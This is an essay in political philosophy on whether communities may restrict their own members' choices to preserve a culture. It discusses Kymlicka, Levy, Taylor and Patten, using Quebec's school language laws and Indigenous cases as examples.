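# Protecting a Culture Against Its Own Members' Choices

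## What it means to protect a culture from its own members

A culture can disappear without anyone suppressing it. Its members move to the city, marry outsiders, or raise their children in a more widely spoken language, and after a few generations nobody follows their great-grandparents' customs. Governments and communities try to prevent this in ways that range from funding schools to punishing people who leave. Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s, and especially since 1990, about which of these methods are legitimate.

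In Quebec, eight families from the French-speaking majority sued to send their children to English public schools. The province admits only children who have had English schooling in Canada or whose parents had it at primary level, and these children did not qualify. The families lost, finally at the Supreme Court of Canada in *Gosselin (Tutor of) v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2005). The judges based their decision on a constitutional compromise about minority schooling, so they did not settle the moral question of whether a community may limit its own members' choices to preserve its culture.

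### Outsiders and members

Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka. In *The New Debate over Minority Rights*, Kymlicka (2001) distinguishes two kinds of claims a group might make. An external protection shields the group from the larger society's decisions, such as its economic or political pressure. An internal restriction limits the liberty of the group's own members to protect its culture from dissent, such as a member's decision to stop following a custom.

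*Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (Kymlicka, 1998) gives clear examples of external protection. States have often encouraged settlers to move into a minority's homeland until they outnumber the locals. Canada's first prime minister, John A. Macdonald, expected settlers to "swamp" the Métis. A minority may respond by making newcomers wait some years before they can vote in local elections. This rule restricts newcomers without limiting the choices of the minority's own members.

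One example of an internal restriction comes from the Pueblo of the American Southwest, an Indigenous people with their own semi-sovereign government. Pueblo who became Protestants and withdrew from traditional religious duties lost access to communal resources, under a rule that took nothing from outsiders. The political theorist Jacob Levy discusses the case in his 1997 essay *Classifying Cultural Rights*.

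Many measures both protect a culture from outsiders and restrict its own members. In the countries that British settlers founded, the law has repeatedly barred Indigenous people from selling their land to anyone except the Crown or its successor. This keeps outsiders from buying up the territory, but it also prevents owners from selling as they wish in order to move away, and they cannot easily borrow against the land. Levy points out that the balance between protection and restriction depends on the rule's details. A ban on all sales restricts members more than a ban on sales to outsiders. Some versions stop only the individual owner from selling, while others also stop the tribe as a whole.

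Levy goes further and argues that rules aimed at outsiders often restrict members at least as much, because they usually restrict dealings between the two. Suppose a group of 1,000 people lives among 100,000 others, and a rule forbids 500 transactions, each between a different member and a different outsider. The rule affects half the members and one in 200 outsiders.

Language laws are hard to place for the same reason. Levy classes Quebec's as restrictions on outsiders, with its limits on English shop signs as the leading example. He leaves out France's comparable Toubon law because the supposed threat there came mainly from French speakers who had adopted English words. But the parents in *Gosselin* were French speakers too. Kymlicka's list of protections a minority may want against incoming settlers includes a rule that publicly funded schools will teach the settlers only in the local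 language. The same rule becomes an internal restriction when it is applied to the minority's own children.

### What is lost, and how

Part of the difficulty is that a living language is a collective good, which people can enjoy only together and no one can secure alone. A Quebec mother who wants her daughter to shop, work and argue in French needs several million other people to keep doing so. Her own choice of school will not determine whether the language survives, but the sum of such choices might. Each family can therefore reasonably ignore its own effect, even if it would be sorry to see the language disappear. A collective good can also decline because people stop wanting it, and from the outside this looks much like a decline they regret.

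Language shift is a community's move from one language to another, usually over two or three generations. In a typical family, the grandparents speak little besides the old language, their children speak both and use the new one at work, and the grandchildren understand the old one but answer in the new. This can happen without anyone deciding to give the language up. By the time the loss is obvious, the people who could most easily have prevented it, by speaking the language to their children, are old. Shift also divides members by age, since parents make most of the choices and children live with the result.

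What is lost depends on whether we mean a culture's existence or its character. A culture exists as long as its community does, and its character is the customs and beliefs the community has at a given time. French Quebec before 1960 was strongly Catholic, and the Church ran most of its schools and hospitals. Within a generation it had become the urban, secular consumer society that Kymlicka describes, but its people went on speaking French throughout. Levy similarly observes that Jews who do not believe have turned the tradition into something different but still distinctively Jewish.

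The distinction matters because preserving a culture's character requires far more control over its members than preserving the community's existence. A government may need some say over schools and public business to keep its community in existence, but keeping the community as it is requires someone to watch what people believe, whom they marry and how they dress. Even well-meant protection can shift from the first aim to the second. The legal scholar James Crawford, whom Levy quotes, worried that when courts recognise Aboriginal customary law they may confine Aboriginal people to it, at the expense of "the autonomy to change or even to abandon customary ways".

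Kymlicka treats language as part of a culture's existence. He is concerned with societal cultures, which are concentrated in a territory and share a language that people use in most institutions, from schools and media to law, work and government. On that account, a law about the language of schooling protects the community itself, while a law about religion protects only its present character. Ireland is an awkward case for this view, because most Irish people took up English long ago and few of them would agree that the Irish stopped being a people when they did.

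### From adding an option to penalising exit

Measures also differ in what they do to a member who wants something else, and here it helps to think of a scale.

The mildest measures add an option. A government that funds a school in the minority language, or prints ballots in it, lets people do in their own language what the majority already does in its own. Levy notes that such help uses taxpayers' money but does not restrict their liberty. Stronger measures change the price of an option, such as tax relief for parents who choose the minority school. Parents can still choose another school, but it becomes more expensive by comparison, and a large enough price difference decides the choice for a poor family.

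Stronger measures remove an option, as Quebec did for the families in *Gosselin*. But the rule covered only publicly funded schooling, so for parents who could pay for an unsubsidised private school or move to Ontario, it made the option harder to get rather than removing it. The most severe measures penalise leaving. The Hutterites, a religious group who hold their property in common, expelled members who gave up the faith and refused them any share of the property. Such penalties affect the right of exit, a member's freedom to leave the group, which is real only if the member can afford to leave and knows of alternatives.

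Quebec's school policy became much more restrictive in eight years. A 1969 law confirmed that parents could choose the language of their children's schooling. A 1974 law required children to show sufficient knowledge of English before an English school could admit them, and the 1977 charter closed English schools to most families in which neither parent had attended one.

The scale measures pressure on a member's choices, so it is a poor guide to how bad a measure is overall. A ban on English shop signs removes an option, but most people could live with it, while a heavy fee for leaving the community may be close to imprisonment for someone who has never owned anything privately.

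The kind of claim a group makes also matters, because different kinds need different arguments. Working from actual cases, Levy sorted cultural groups' claims into eight kinds, a list he says is meant to be useful rather than exhaustive. The first two columns below follow his scheme, and the third applies the scale to it.

| Kind of claim | Example | Effect on the group's own members |
|---|---|---|
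| Exemption from a general law | Sikhs and motorcycle helmet laws | Adds an option |
| Assistance | Multilingual ballots, funds for ethnic associations | Adds an option or lowers its price |
| Self-government | Catalonia as a unit within Spain | Depends on what the new government does |
| External rules | Quebec's limits on English signs | Aimed at outsiders, but often removes options from members too |
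| Internal rules | Mennonite shunning, disowning a child who marries out | Penalises departure |
| Recognition of traditional law | Customary family law or land title | Adds an option if members may choose which law applies, removes one if they may not |
| Representation | The separate Māori voting roll in New Zealand | Little direct effect |
| Symbolic claims | A country's name, its national holidays | Little direct effect |

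Levy objects that earlier classifications, including Kymlicka's, group claims by who makes them. The same American Indian tribes may seek both self-government and an exemption from drug laws for the religious use of peyote. But an argument for the peyote exemption has much more in common with the argument that let Catholics and Jews keep ceremonial wine during Prohibition than with an argument for self-government.

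He also thinks the division into internal and external is too coarse, and cites the Pueblo case as evidence. When a Jewish congregation in the United States shuts out a former member, a private association is enforcing an internal rule, and the person keeps the same rights as a citizen. But when the Pueblo shut out a convert, the body enforcing the religious custom is also the government and the keeper of the common property. One can defend each of these three powers separately and still object to one body holding all of them.

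Levy uses this to argue that Kymlicka and his best-known opponent, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, are partly discussing different cases. Kukathas defends the rules of voluntary associations, while Kymlicka's case is strongest against rules backed by a government. Levy seems right that it matters who enforces a rule. We can't fully place a measure on the scale without knowing whether a state, a church or a family applies it, and whether the member can get out of the enforcer's reach.

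### What the protection is for

How much a community may ask of its members depends on the reason for protecting the culture.

The reason to protect a culture may be the interests of its current members. According to Kymlicka's *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, the philosopher Joseph Raz holds that a person's ability to choose well among good lives depends on access to a flourishing culture and on the respect that others show it. If that is right, an old woman who speaks only the local language has a serious complaint when the clinic and the post office stop using it. This reason also seems to limit what a group may do. Xavier Boileau explains that on the liberal view collective rights hold only so far as they serve individuals, so no group may use them to force a practice on its members. But that conclusion needs further argument, because when a good is collective, each person who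 leaves lowers its value for those who stay. A concern for individuals does not by itself settle whether the leaver's liberty or the stayer's interest should give way.

A community may instead be acting for members who are still small children or not yet born. A girl who goes to English schools will probably grow up to have English friends, English books and no grievance. If the law had sent her to French schools, she would probably have become attached to a French life. Her interests depend on what the adults choose, so they are a weak guide to what the adults should choose. The argument is stronger where language shift cuts people off from others, as when grandchildren cannot talk to their grandparents, or lose one language before they have a secure place among speakers of the other.

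A culture may also be worth preserving for its own sake, as people preserve a cathedral that has lost its congregation. Communitarians, who see individuals as formed by their communities, often deny that a community's interests reduce to those of its members. Kymlicka gives the liberal reply that once individuals no longer find a practice worthwhile, the community has no independent interest in keeping it going.

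Suppose that every living speaker of a small language, well informed and under no pressure, decided to raise the next generation in another one. The interests of present members would give no reason to stop them, and the interests of future members would give little. Only the value of the culture itself would give a substantial reason, and it would have to outweigh the considered wishes of everyone the culture belongs to. In actual communities, some members usually want to keep the language and others do not, and those who leave it are often under pressure. In practice, therefore, the case for protection rests mainly on the interests of present members.

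The debate has four main positions. Kymlicka holds that a liberal state may protect a minority against the larger society but should not let the minority restrict its members' basic civil and political rights for the sake of the culture. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor holds that a community may make its culture's survival a common goal and pass laws to support it, as long as it respects fundamental rights. In Kymlicka's reading, Taylor mixes an argument from freedom with the claim that a group's survival is valuable in itself. The philosophers Jürgen Habermas, Kwame Anthony Appiah and Jeremy Waldron hold, on differing grounds, that no culture has a right to survive once its members no longer want to carry it on. Kukathas holds that a group may keep its members to its rules, even illiberal ones, as long as they are free to leave. According to Marlies Galenkamp, he and Kymlicka disagree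 because Kymlicka puts autonomy at the centre of liberalism and Kukathas puts tolerance there.

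## Kymlicka: protection against outsiders, not against members

Kymlicka worked out his position in reply to Taylor. As a student in the 1980s, he admired the American liberal philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, who held that people should choose their own way of life and that a just society makes up for disadvantages they did not choose. Taylor thought this kind of liberalism was self-defeating. According to *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On* (Kymlicka 2016), Taylor argued that people learn to choose a life for themselves only in a certain kind of society and culture, so anyone who values free choice should want to protect that culture. But liberals, Taylor said, see people as separate atoms and want the state to stay neutral between ways of life, so they cannot support that protection. As evidence, he pointed to Canadian liberals who had opposed measures to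 protect Aboriginal and Québécois cultures.

Kymlicka accepted the first half of this and rejected the second. *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), his doctoral dissertation, argues that liberals have reasons of their own to protect a minority's culture. *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) turns this into a general theory of what states owe their minorities. Most defenders of minority rights at the time relied on communitarian arguments. Kymlicka avoided them because, as he explains in a later interview with Peonidis, he already thought communitarianism had a dangerous tendency to limit people's freedom to question traditional ways of life.

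### From freedom to minority rights

A girl who is free to choose her life can choose only among lives that exist around her and that she understands. She can plan to become a notary or a nun only if some people do these things and she knows roughly why anyone would. She gets this understanding from the language and history she grows up with, which Kymlicka, quoting Dworkin, calls a "shared vocabulary of tradition and convention". He thinks societal cultures supply this vocabulary, because their schools, media and workplaces cover most of life.

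If he is right, a secure culture is what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever they want from life, like liberties and an income. Callan (2016), looking back on the 1989 book, reports Kymlicka's complaint that liberals had relied on this good without acknowledging it. A majority can overlook this good without much harm, since little threatens its culture.

So far the argument shows only that people need some culture. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that nobody needs their ancestors' particular culture in the way they need food and shelter. Watson (2009), in *Culture, Autonomy, and Nationhood*, a law thesis that Kymlicka helped to supervise, closely follows Kymlicka's reply. Kymlicka grants that people can change cultures, but compares doing so to taking a vow of perpetual poverty. A few people choose to live at bare subsistence, but a just state may not leave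 everyone there, because wanting more is so normal and going without is so hard. He thinks people may reasonably expect to keep their own culture for the same reason. Kukathas, in *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, quotes Kymlicka's further claim that most people would give up a wider freedom so that their own nation could continue.

Kymlicka then turns to equality. Dworkin had imagined shipwrecked people who divide an island's resources by auction, each with the same amount to spend. In the 1989 book, Kymlicka changes the story so that two ships arrive, one large and one small, and the passengers bid by computer before they go ashore. Everyone is content with the result until they land and discover that the two ships come from different nations. The people from the small ship now own fair shares of an island where most of their neighbours speak another language. They can assimilate, or they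 can keep their culture by spending much of what they have to live near one another, an expense the people from the large ship don't face.

Suppose a radio station costs $90,000 a year to run in any language, and a district has 9,000 speakers of one language and 1,000 of another. If each group pays for its own station, each majority member pays $10 a year and each minority member pays $90. Liberals like Dworkin expect people to pay for their own choices, including expensive tastes, but want society to compensate people for bad circumstances. Nobody chooses to be born into the smaller group, so Kymlicka counts minority status as a circumstance.

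A majority can outvote a minority as well as outbid it, without taking away anyone's individual rights. In his paper on human rights, Kymlicka mentions that revolutionary France broke up the Basque and Breton regions when it divided the country into 83 departments, and that Spanish schools in the American Southwest closed after 1848. A government can stay out of religion, but it cannot stay out of language, because it has to run its courts and schools in some language. A language without a public role seldom lasts long.

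Equality therefore supports external protections. A minority may need a province where it forms the majority, official status for its language, land that outsiders cannot buy, or a veto on matters that affect its survival. These measures burden outsiders, who may find it harder to buy land or get services in their own language. Kymlicka accepts this burden because he thinks members of the minority would lose far more without the protections.

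Kymlicka reserves the full set of rights for national minorities, which had their own institutions on their own territory before a larger state absorbed them. Immigrants can claim fair terms of integration, such as changes to the majority's institutions that let them take part as equals. They have the same interest in a familiar culture, but he says that letting them govern part of the country would repeat what colonising settlers did.

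### Why the argument protects members too

The same premises limit what a minority may do with its powers. Kymlicka thinks a culture matters because it lets people choose how to live, which includes changing their minds. A council that punishes a woman for leaving the traditional religion harms the interest that justified giving it power.

The argument from equality does not support the council either. It justifies measures that offset the disadvantage of belonging to a smaller group. When a member stops attending the ceremonies, the others may lose something they love, but they lose it through her choice about her own life. An English Canadian whose church choir folds because the neighbours have stopped singing has no claim against them, and a minority's members have no better claim against one another.

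This is also why Kymlicka protects a culture's existence, which the 1989 book calls its structure, but not its character. To an elderly Catholic in the Quebec of 1965, French Canada may have seemed to be dying. For Kymlicka, its members were using their culture, in French, to decide to live differently. He still holds that the interest in autonomy that justifies protecting a culture's structure also requires letting its members change its character.

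Kymlicka uses "internal restrictions" for rules that limit members' basic civil and political liberties for the sake of tradition or religious orthodoxy. He does not count jury duty or military service, which limit people's liberty but uphold liberal institutions. Watson suggests that Kymlicka may care less about whom a rule restricts than about which liberty it takes away, and that reading fits Kymlicka's treatment of the harder cases.

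### One power, two uses

But the same power can protect a group from outsiders or restrict its own members. Suppose a tribe gains control over its schools, its land and who lives on its territory. It can teach in its own language, stop developers from buying its land and keep settlers from outvoting it. It can also stop teaching girls science, deny a house plot to a family that has changed its religion and expel a critic as a non-resident.

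Kymlicka's example is the common ownership of reserve land, which keeps outsiders out but also makes it harder for members to borrow. He calls this a significant restriction on their liberty but accepts it because it violates no basic right and is an unavoidable by-product of the external protection. This justification is easy to abuse. Levy showed that rules aimed at outsiders usually restrict members as well, so a council can describe many restrictions as by-products. Members' protection therefore depends mostly on the condition that no basic right is violated, and somebody has to enforce that condition.

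Kymlicka says that all governments should be accountable for respecting the basic rights of the people they govern, and that self-government for a minority should include institutions that enforce those rights. But he also explains why minorities have good reason to distrust the majority's institutions. Majorities did away with Indigenous decision-making by consultation and consensus, and justified this as bringing democracy. Until 1960, Canada let Indians vote only if they gave up their Indian status, and with it any claim to take part in their people's self-government. A tribe might accept all these rights and still object to having the majority's judges apply them.

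Kymlicka separates whether a minority's rule is unjust from who may correct it. In *Multicultural Citizenship* he suggests that liberals should treat an illiberal national minority much as they would an illiberal foreign country. They may criticise it, support reformers inside it, offer incentives, and press for international human rights bodies to which both the minority and the state would answer. He reserves force for gross and systematic abuses such as slavery, genocide or mass expulsion.

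Joseph Raz is stricter. As Kymlicka summarises him, illiberal groups have no claim to support unless they abandon or neutralise their illiberal practices. Kymlicka replies that Raz never explains how a state acquired the authority to impose liberal norms on peoples it colonised. That reply does not apply to immigrants, and most liberals who defend minority rights agree with Raz that the state may insist on liberal norms for immigrant groups.

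Kymlicka sets firmer conditions when a group asks the state to enforce its decisions. He would let believers consult their own religious authorities about divorce, but would have the state enforce a religious tribunal's rulings only if the tribunal meets standards such as informed consent, due process and non-discrimination. He expects the same concern for individuals from the majority. In his interview with Peonidis, he condemns the French ban on headscarves in schools. If relatives coerce some girls into wearing one, he says, the state should stop the coercion and leave the others free to choose.

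Kymlicka's restraint towards national minorities harms dissenters inside them. A convert whose own council has cut her off from the common land may wait many years while outsiders criticise the council and offer it incentives to change. Kymlicka can make the serious reply that conquest gave the larger state no right to rescue her by force, but this does not help her.

### What he says about Quebec

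Quebec is different because Kymlicka does not regard its people as an illiberal minority. He cites polls showing no statistical difference in liberal values between national minorities and majorities. The question there is whether a liberal society may adopt a few less liberal laws to keep its language.

In his 1998 paper on human rights, he leans towards yes, at least for newcomers. On the evidence he cites, a language lasts across generations only where its speakers are a majority in some territory and people need it to get ahead. If migrants to that territory can study and work in the language of the country's majority, the local language may lose both advantages. So a minority may need its language to be the only official one there. He calls this the obvious rationale for sending immigrants' children in Quebec to French schools.

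In *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001), in passages that Watson quotes at length, Kymlicka is less comfortable. He discusses the schooling rule for immigrants and the requirement of French on commercial signs. Critics call such policies illiberal. "And perhaps they are," he writes, and he calls the choice "a genuine dilemma". French-speaking Quebecers once saw their nation in ethnic terms, and he thinks it took these laws to persuade them that newcomers would join French-speaking society instead of strengthening the English side. Strict respect for individual choice might have prevented the shift to a more open idea of the nation. He gives no definite answer on whether this gain justifies the laws, and says it depends on how serious the violation is. He considers restricting the language of shop signs less serious than restricting newspapers, churches or private schools.

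This position is softer than his general theory suggests, because he weighs a loss of liberty against a gain instead of ruling out the loss. The gain is persuading an established community to accept newcomers, which is no reason to restrict the French-speaking parents in *Gosselin*, whose children already belonged to that community.

A better defense of the rule against those parents, using Kymlicka's ideas, would start from basic rights. Democracies typically fund schools only in the majority's language, and few people think this violates anyone's fundamental freedoms. If so, Quebec's rule burdens its members without violating their basic liberties. The parents could answer that Quebec does fund English schools but closes them to some families because of where the parents went to school. On most views of equal treatment, providing an option selectively is worse than not providing it at all,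 and the distinction between external protections and internal restrictions does not settle how much worse.

### Survival without restrictions

Watson's central objection is that external protections may not be enough to sustain a culture. A minority may have everything Kymlicka would give it: a province, an official language, and its own schools and land. But the majority's cities are still bigger and offer more jobs. Each member would like the culture to last but does better by moving to the city and leaving others to maintain it. If enough members go, the culture disappears, though no outsider has done anything to it. Levy, whom Watson follows here, says that leaving is then too easy and that the only remedy may be to make it harder. In that case, Kymlicka cannot both enable every national minority to sustain itself and forbid minorities to restrict their members.

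Kymlicka has part of an answer in his claim that the state should ensure that national groups have the opportunity to sustain themselves "if they so choose". A community whose members drift away under fair terms has had that opportunity. This answer works well enough where people have lost interest in the culture, but less well where most of them want to stay but leave for better wages. For that case, his remarks on language suggest making the minority's language the one people need for good jobs at home. Such a policy puts pressure on employers, newcomers and members, but members remain free to leave.

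Watson takes a harder line on the economics. He denies that anyone has a general claim to equal opportunities in every culture, and thinks a state may even encourage people to leave a culture that fails them. He makes an exception where the state caused the failure, as he thinks it did for some Aboriginal communities. If a culture could survive only by restricting its members, he would weigh their loss of liberty against what they would suffer if it collapsed. He points out that Kymlicka tolerates military service, a severe demand, presumably because so much depends on it. By this test Watson accepts Quebec's departures from liberal norms. Kymlicka's remarks on Quebec involve the same kind of weighing, so his ban on internal restrictions seems in practice to be a strong presumption against them.

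### Members who lose less by leaving

Kymlicka says that the hardship of changing cultures varies with a person's age, the pace of the change and how alike the two cultures are, but he concludes that nobody should have to bear it. Watson finds this too general. A bilingual student of twenty may lose little by moving into the majority's world, while her grandmother, who speaks one language, may lose nearly everything. Watson would also replace the comparison to poverty, because he thinks demanding one's own culture is more like demanding a steady job and a house in the suburbs than demanding something above subsistence. People also find meaningful options in smaller communities. A Chinese Canadian in Richmond, British Columbia, may get her idea of a worthwhile career from her immigrant neighbourhood, which is not a societal culture.

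Kymlicka concedes much of this. He agrees with the political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev that the interest in one's own culture may not hold for very small cultures, and with Callan and Helder De Schutter that it may not hold where cultures merge slowly over a long time. But he denies that minority rights depend on it. Conquest and broken agreements give further and often more direct grounds. So does the conduct of majorities, who guard their own language and self-government but call minorities collectivist for wanting the same. In a footnote to the 1998 paper, he imagines the United Nations voting to merge the Americas into one Spanish-speaking state, and he knew of no English-speaking Canadian or American who would agree.

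With this reply, the theory no longer has to show that leaving the culture would be hard for any given member, because a claim based on a broken treaty holds either way. But the claim is against the larger state, so the grandmother can use it to ask for a clinic in her language, not to object to the student moving away.

The appeal to double standards is less straightforward. Majority governments make demands on their own citizens, including schooling in the national language, and a minority government can ask why it may not do the same. Kymlicka has to answer that both governments must leave their members free to challenge and revise the practices they inherit, a condition he says any recognisably liberal theory needs. This would stop either government from punishing heresy, but it would probably allow both to choose the language of the public schools.

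### Whether a language belongs to the structure

Another of the 2016 commentators, Avigail Eisenberg, complained that Kymlicka never properly explained what separates a culture's structure from its character, or how a court could apply the distinction, and Kymlicka agreed. The problem is sharpest for language. He treats a shared language as part of the structure, so in his scheme a people can survive giving up its church, though changed, but not giving up its language. Yet families give up a language much as they give up going to Mass, one household at a time, and it is not obvious why a government should treat leaving the church as a use of the culture and giving up the language as its destruction.

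The best defence of the line is that a government can do without an official church but must choose a language for its courts and schools, and so cannot avoid favouring some language. This makes language a proper subject for law. It supports rules about public institutions, but gives no reason to interfere with what parents speak at dinner or with a private school that takes no public money.

Kymlicka might add that people who lose their language lose access to everything they understand. That is true if the loss is sudden, but if it takes three generations, hardly anyone need lose that access, because each generation grows up fluent in some language. This is the slow merging that he conceded to De Schutter and Callan. The distinction between a culture's existence and its character then seems more like a rough guide to what a government cannot avoid deciding than a division between two parts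 of a culture.

### Patten: fair conditions

The political theorist Alan Patten also defends minority rights from liberal premises, but he argues that the state owes minority cultures fair conditions, whether or not they survive. As Kymlicka describes *Equal Recognition* (2014), Patten compares a state's policies to a text, which has to appear in some font. A tax office, for example, has to write its letters in some language. When the state mostly uses the majority's language, the minority has a claim to a proportional share of the money spent this way. If the state spends $100 million and a tenth of the population speaks the minority's language, the minority has a claim to $10 million. Economic well-being, democratic functioning or political stability can override this claim.

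This avoids several of the difficulties above, because nobody has to show that each member needs the old culture or distinguish the culture's structure from its character. A minority that receives its share and still loses speakers of its language has no further complaint on this ground, and its share gives it no right to keep them.

Kymlicka thinks the comparison with fonts leaves out how states use language to build nations. A printer picks a font because a text needs one, but a state teaches its citizens that they are one people because they share a language, and then claims the right to govern itself on that basis. He concludes that national minorities should have the same power to build a nation, and that Patten is wrong to apply the same proportional rule to them and to immigrants.

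If the district divides $100,000 in proportion to numbers, the majority gets $90,000 and has a radio station, while the minority gets $10,000 and has none. A defender of Patten can say that if the state paid for a minority station anyway, it would be deciding in advance that the minority's language should survive. Kymlicka would give the minority its own government, with a budget and schools. That government could do much more for the language, but it could also use its powers on members who would rather speak another one.

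## Taylor: survival as a goal a community may legislate for

Charles Taylor thinks a government may, within limits, legislate for a culture's survival. Jean-Félix Chénier recounts in *Charles Taylor et l'abandon de la survivance* (2003) that Taylor ran for the federal parliament several times in the 1960s and campaigned against Quebec sovereignty in the 1980 referendum. But Taylor believed that English Canadians were judging Quebec's language laws by too narrow an idea of liberalism. In *The Politics of Recognition*, an essay from the early 1990s, he describes that idea and a wider one that he prefers.

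### A state with no view of the good life

On the narrow idea, a state should take no view of how its citizens ought to live. Taylor finds the clearest version in Ronald Dworkin, who distinguishes people's substantive commitments, which are their views about what makes a life good, from their procedural commitment to treat one another fairly whatever those views are. Dworkin thinks only the procedural commitment should unite a liberal society. If a devout majority passed laws to make everyone pious, it would in effect tell other citizens that their view of life was worth less than its own, and so would fail to treat them with equal respect. Taylor traces this thought to Kant, for whom a person's dignity lies in the power to work out a view of the good life, whichever view the person reaches.

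Quebec's language laws fail this standard. When Taylor wrote, they restricted access to English schools, required firms with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in any other language. Critics in English Canada objected that laws serving a collective goal can override individual rights. They also argued that such laws tend to discriminate, because the goal belongs to one national group and other people live in the same territory. The school law treated citizens differently by design, since Canadian anglophones could choose English schools and francophones could not.

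These objections contributed to the opposition to the Meech Lake Accord, a set of constitutional amendments that failed in 1990. The Accord would have recognised Quebec as a "distinct society" and made that recognition a guide for judges interpreting the rest of the constitution, including the Charter of Rights. Taylor thought that old prejudice against Quebec explained some of the opposition, but that the opposition also contained a serious philosophical position.

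### More than keeping French available

Taylor considers the suggestion that a neutral state could still support French by treating it as a resource that individuals may want to use, like clean air or green spaces. He thinks this might describe some of Canada's federal bilingualism policy, but not what Quebec's governments were trying to do.

Suppose that Canada guaranteed French courts, schools and television forever, and that over sixty years every family in Quebec chose the English ones. French would still be available to anyone who wanted it, and the state would have given French speakers the fair share that Patten asks for. But *survivance*, the French Canadian term for the community's survival, would have failed, because it requires that people in the future want to use French. Taylor says that policies with this aim "actively seek to create members of the community", by ensuring that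 later generations continue to identify as French speakers. A state that does this can't claim to serve only people's existing preferences.

Taylor accepts that Quebec is not neutral between people who want to remain true to their ancestors' culture and people who want to break away from it for the sake of their own development, but he thinks it can still be liberal. People can pursue some goods only in common, and he thinks this makes those goods a proper matter for public policy. In his view, a society can organise itself around such a good without belittling citizens who don't share it, and whether it is liberal depends on how it treats those citizens and on the rights it gives to everyone. Kymlicka would let a minority's government protect the conditions in which its members choose, while Taylor would also let it favour one of the choices.

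### Which liberties may yield

Taylor holds that a government may never infringe fundamental liberties, including life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion. Nor could cultural differences affect habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention. He distinguishes these liberties from privileges and immunities that are important but that a government may restrict if it has a strong reason. He thinks people overlook this distinction when they claim a fundamental right to commercial signs in the language of their choice. The society must also respect diversity, especially in dealing with people who do not share its goals. He expects tensions, but no greater than those any liberal society faces in combining liberty with equality, or prosperity with justice.

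These limits rule out much of what people fear from a state that tries to preserve a culture. Quebec could not close an English newspaper, jail a critic of its language laws or make anyone attend Mass. Taylor judges a law by which liberty it takes away, whereas Kymlicka looks at whose liberty it takes away. Taylor's test seems more useful for laws that restrict members and outsiders at once.

The difficulty is deciding which liberties are fundamental. Taylor says they are the ones liberals have recognised from the beginning of their tradition. But he also says that protection against discrimination became central to American judicial review only after the Civil War, with the Fourteenth Amendment, and he thinks cultural survival may sometimes override some forms of uniform treatment. If only the oldest liberties were fundamental, the right not to suffer racial discrimination could also be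 overridden, which he surely doesn't intend. He needs some other reason why certain kinds of equal treatment matter more than others.

How we describe a liberty also matters. Free speech is on Taylor's upper tier, and the Supreme Court of Canada treated shop signs as speech when it struck down the ban. The Canadian Charter ranks rights in a way that Taylor could not accept. Its notwithstanding clause, section 33, lets a legislature keep a law in force for renewable five-year terms despite the guarantees of speech, religion, due process and equality. It cannot override the right to vote or the right of official-language minorities to their own schools.

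Someone also has to apply the ranking, and each candidate has a stake in the result. Quebec's legislature would be judging its own goal, and the federal government appoints the judges of the Supreme Court. Chénier cites Pierre-Yves Bonin's objection that Taylor doesn't draw a clear enough line between state action and individual rights. Chénier also cites the American philosopher Michael Walzer, who is more sympathetic. Walzer thinks a society of Taylor's kind can choose neutral liberalism as one of its options, and decide whether to do so as its circumstances change. But his view offers little to a citizen who disagrees with the majority about when to depart from neutrality.

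One could repair the criterion by giving absolute protection to whatever people need to contest the goal itself. A Quebecer who thinks French isn't worth the trouble must be able to say so, publish, organise, vote and leave the province. She doesn't need an English sign over her shop for any of this. The repaired test fits Kymlicka's judgement that restricting signs is less serious than restricting newspapers or churches, but it doesn't settle the question of schools. The parents in *Gosselin* could campaign against the law, but their children might be adults before the campaign succeeded. Taylor does not name school choice among the fundamental liberties, while the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives parents a prior right to choose the kind of education their children receive.

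Respect for minorities does little for these parents either. Quebec's law accommodates anglophones, the recognised minority, by letting them have their own schools. It is more restrictive for francophones who want to break away from the culture, and they belong to the majority. Taylor also asks for respect for anyone who does not share the public goal, which includes these francophones, but it is unclear what that respect would give them beyond the fundamental liberties.

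### Goods that people can have only together

Taylor endorses this second kind of liberalism but says that he cannot argue for it in the essay. An argument for it would have to show that a culture's survival is worth some loss of liberty. Taylor, Joseph Raz and the Canadian legal philosopher Denise Réaume have each developed the theory of collective goods, which contains material for such an argument.

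According to *Irreducibly Social Goods as a Presupposition for the Defense of Collective Right*, Taylor's separate essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" distinguishes convergent goods, which break down into goods for individuals, from irreducibly social goods, which a group shares or which have their meaning only against a common background. A flood wall is a convergent good. The town has to build it together, but its value is that each household stays dry, and any other way of keeping them dry would do as well. Quick wit in Montreal French is an irreducibly social good. The pleasure of a good reply belongs to the woman who makes it, but the reply is good only because thousands of people share the usage she is playing with.

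Taylor's opponents here are utilitarians, who measure value by individual satisfaction. Rothfork, in course notes on the essay, explains that they treat the worth of things as a matter of subjective choice, and so rely, without acknowledging it, on the shared background that makes things satisfying in their particular way.

This argument shows that we cannot describe some goods without mentioning a group, but not that the group's culture has value beyond what it adds to the lives of people who enjoy it. If Montrealers slowly took up English, they would be witty in English, and one kind of wit would be gone. Someone who thinks this would be a loss even if nobody missed it needs the further premise that a variety of good things is valuable whether or not anyone wants them.

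On Raz's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. One woman's interest in living among French speakers hardly seems enough to oblige several million people to keep speaking French. Raz concludes only that individual rights to public goods are unlikely, as James Morauta notes in *Rights and Participatory Goods* (2005). But Raz holds that a group can have a right when its members' interests together justify a duty that no single member's interest would.

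In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) Raz also holds that things are good or bad because of what they contribute, or could contribute, to human lives. He thinks a culture can be good in itself, since taking part in it may be part of a good life and not just a means to one, but that it has no value apart from people's lives. His way of adding up interests is awkward for endangered languages, because five hundred speakers have a weaker claim than five hundred thousand, and every departure weakens it further. An old man with three people left to talk to has a more urgent interest in his language than a Montrealer has in hers, so the remaining speakers can answer that each of them now has more to lose.

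Réaume contributed the idea of a participatory good, a term Goemans credits to her in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*. Morauta defines a participatory good as one that consists in an activity that needs more than one person. Friendship and speaking one's native language are examples. Neighbours who build a flood wall together then enjoy its benefits separately, but the good of a conversation is the shared activity itself.

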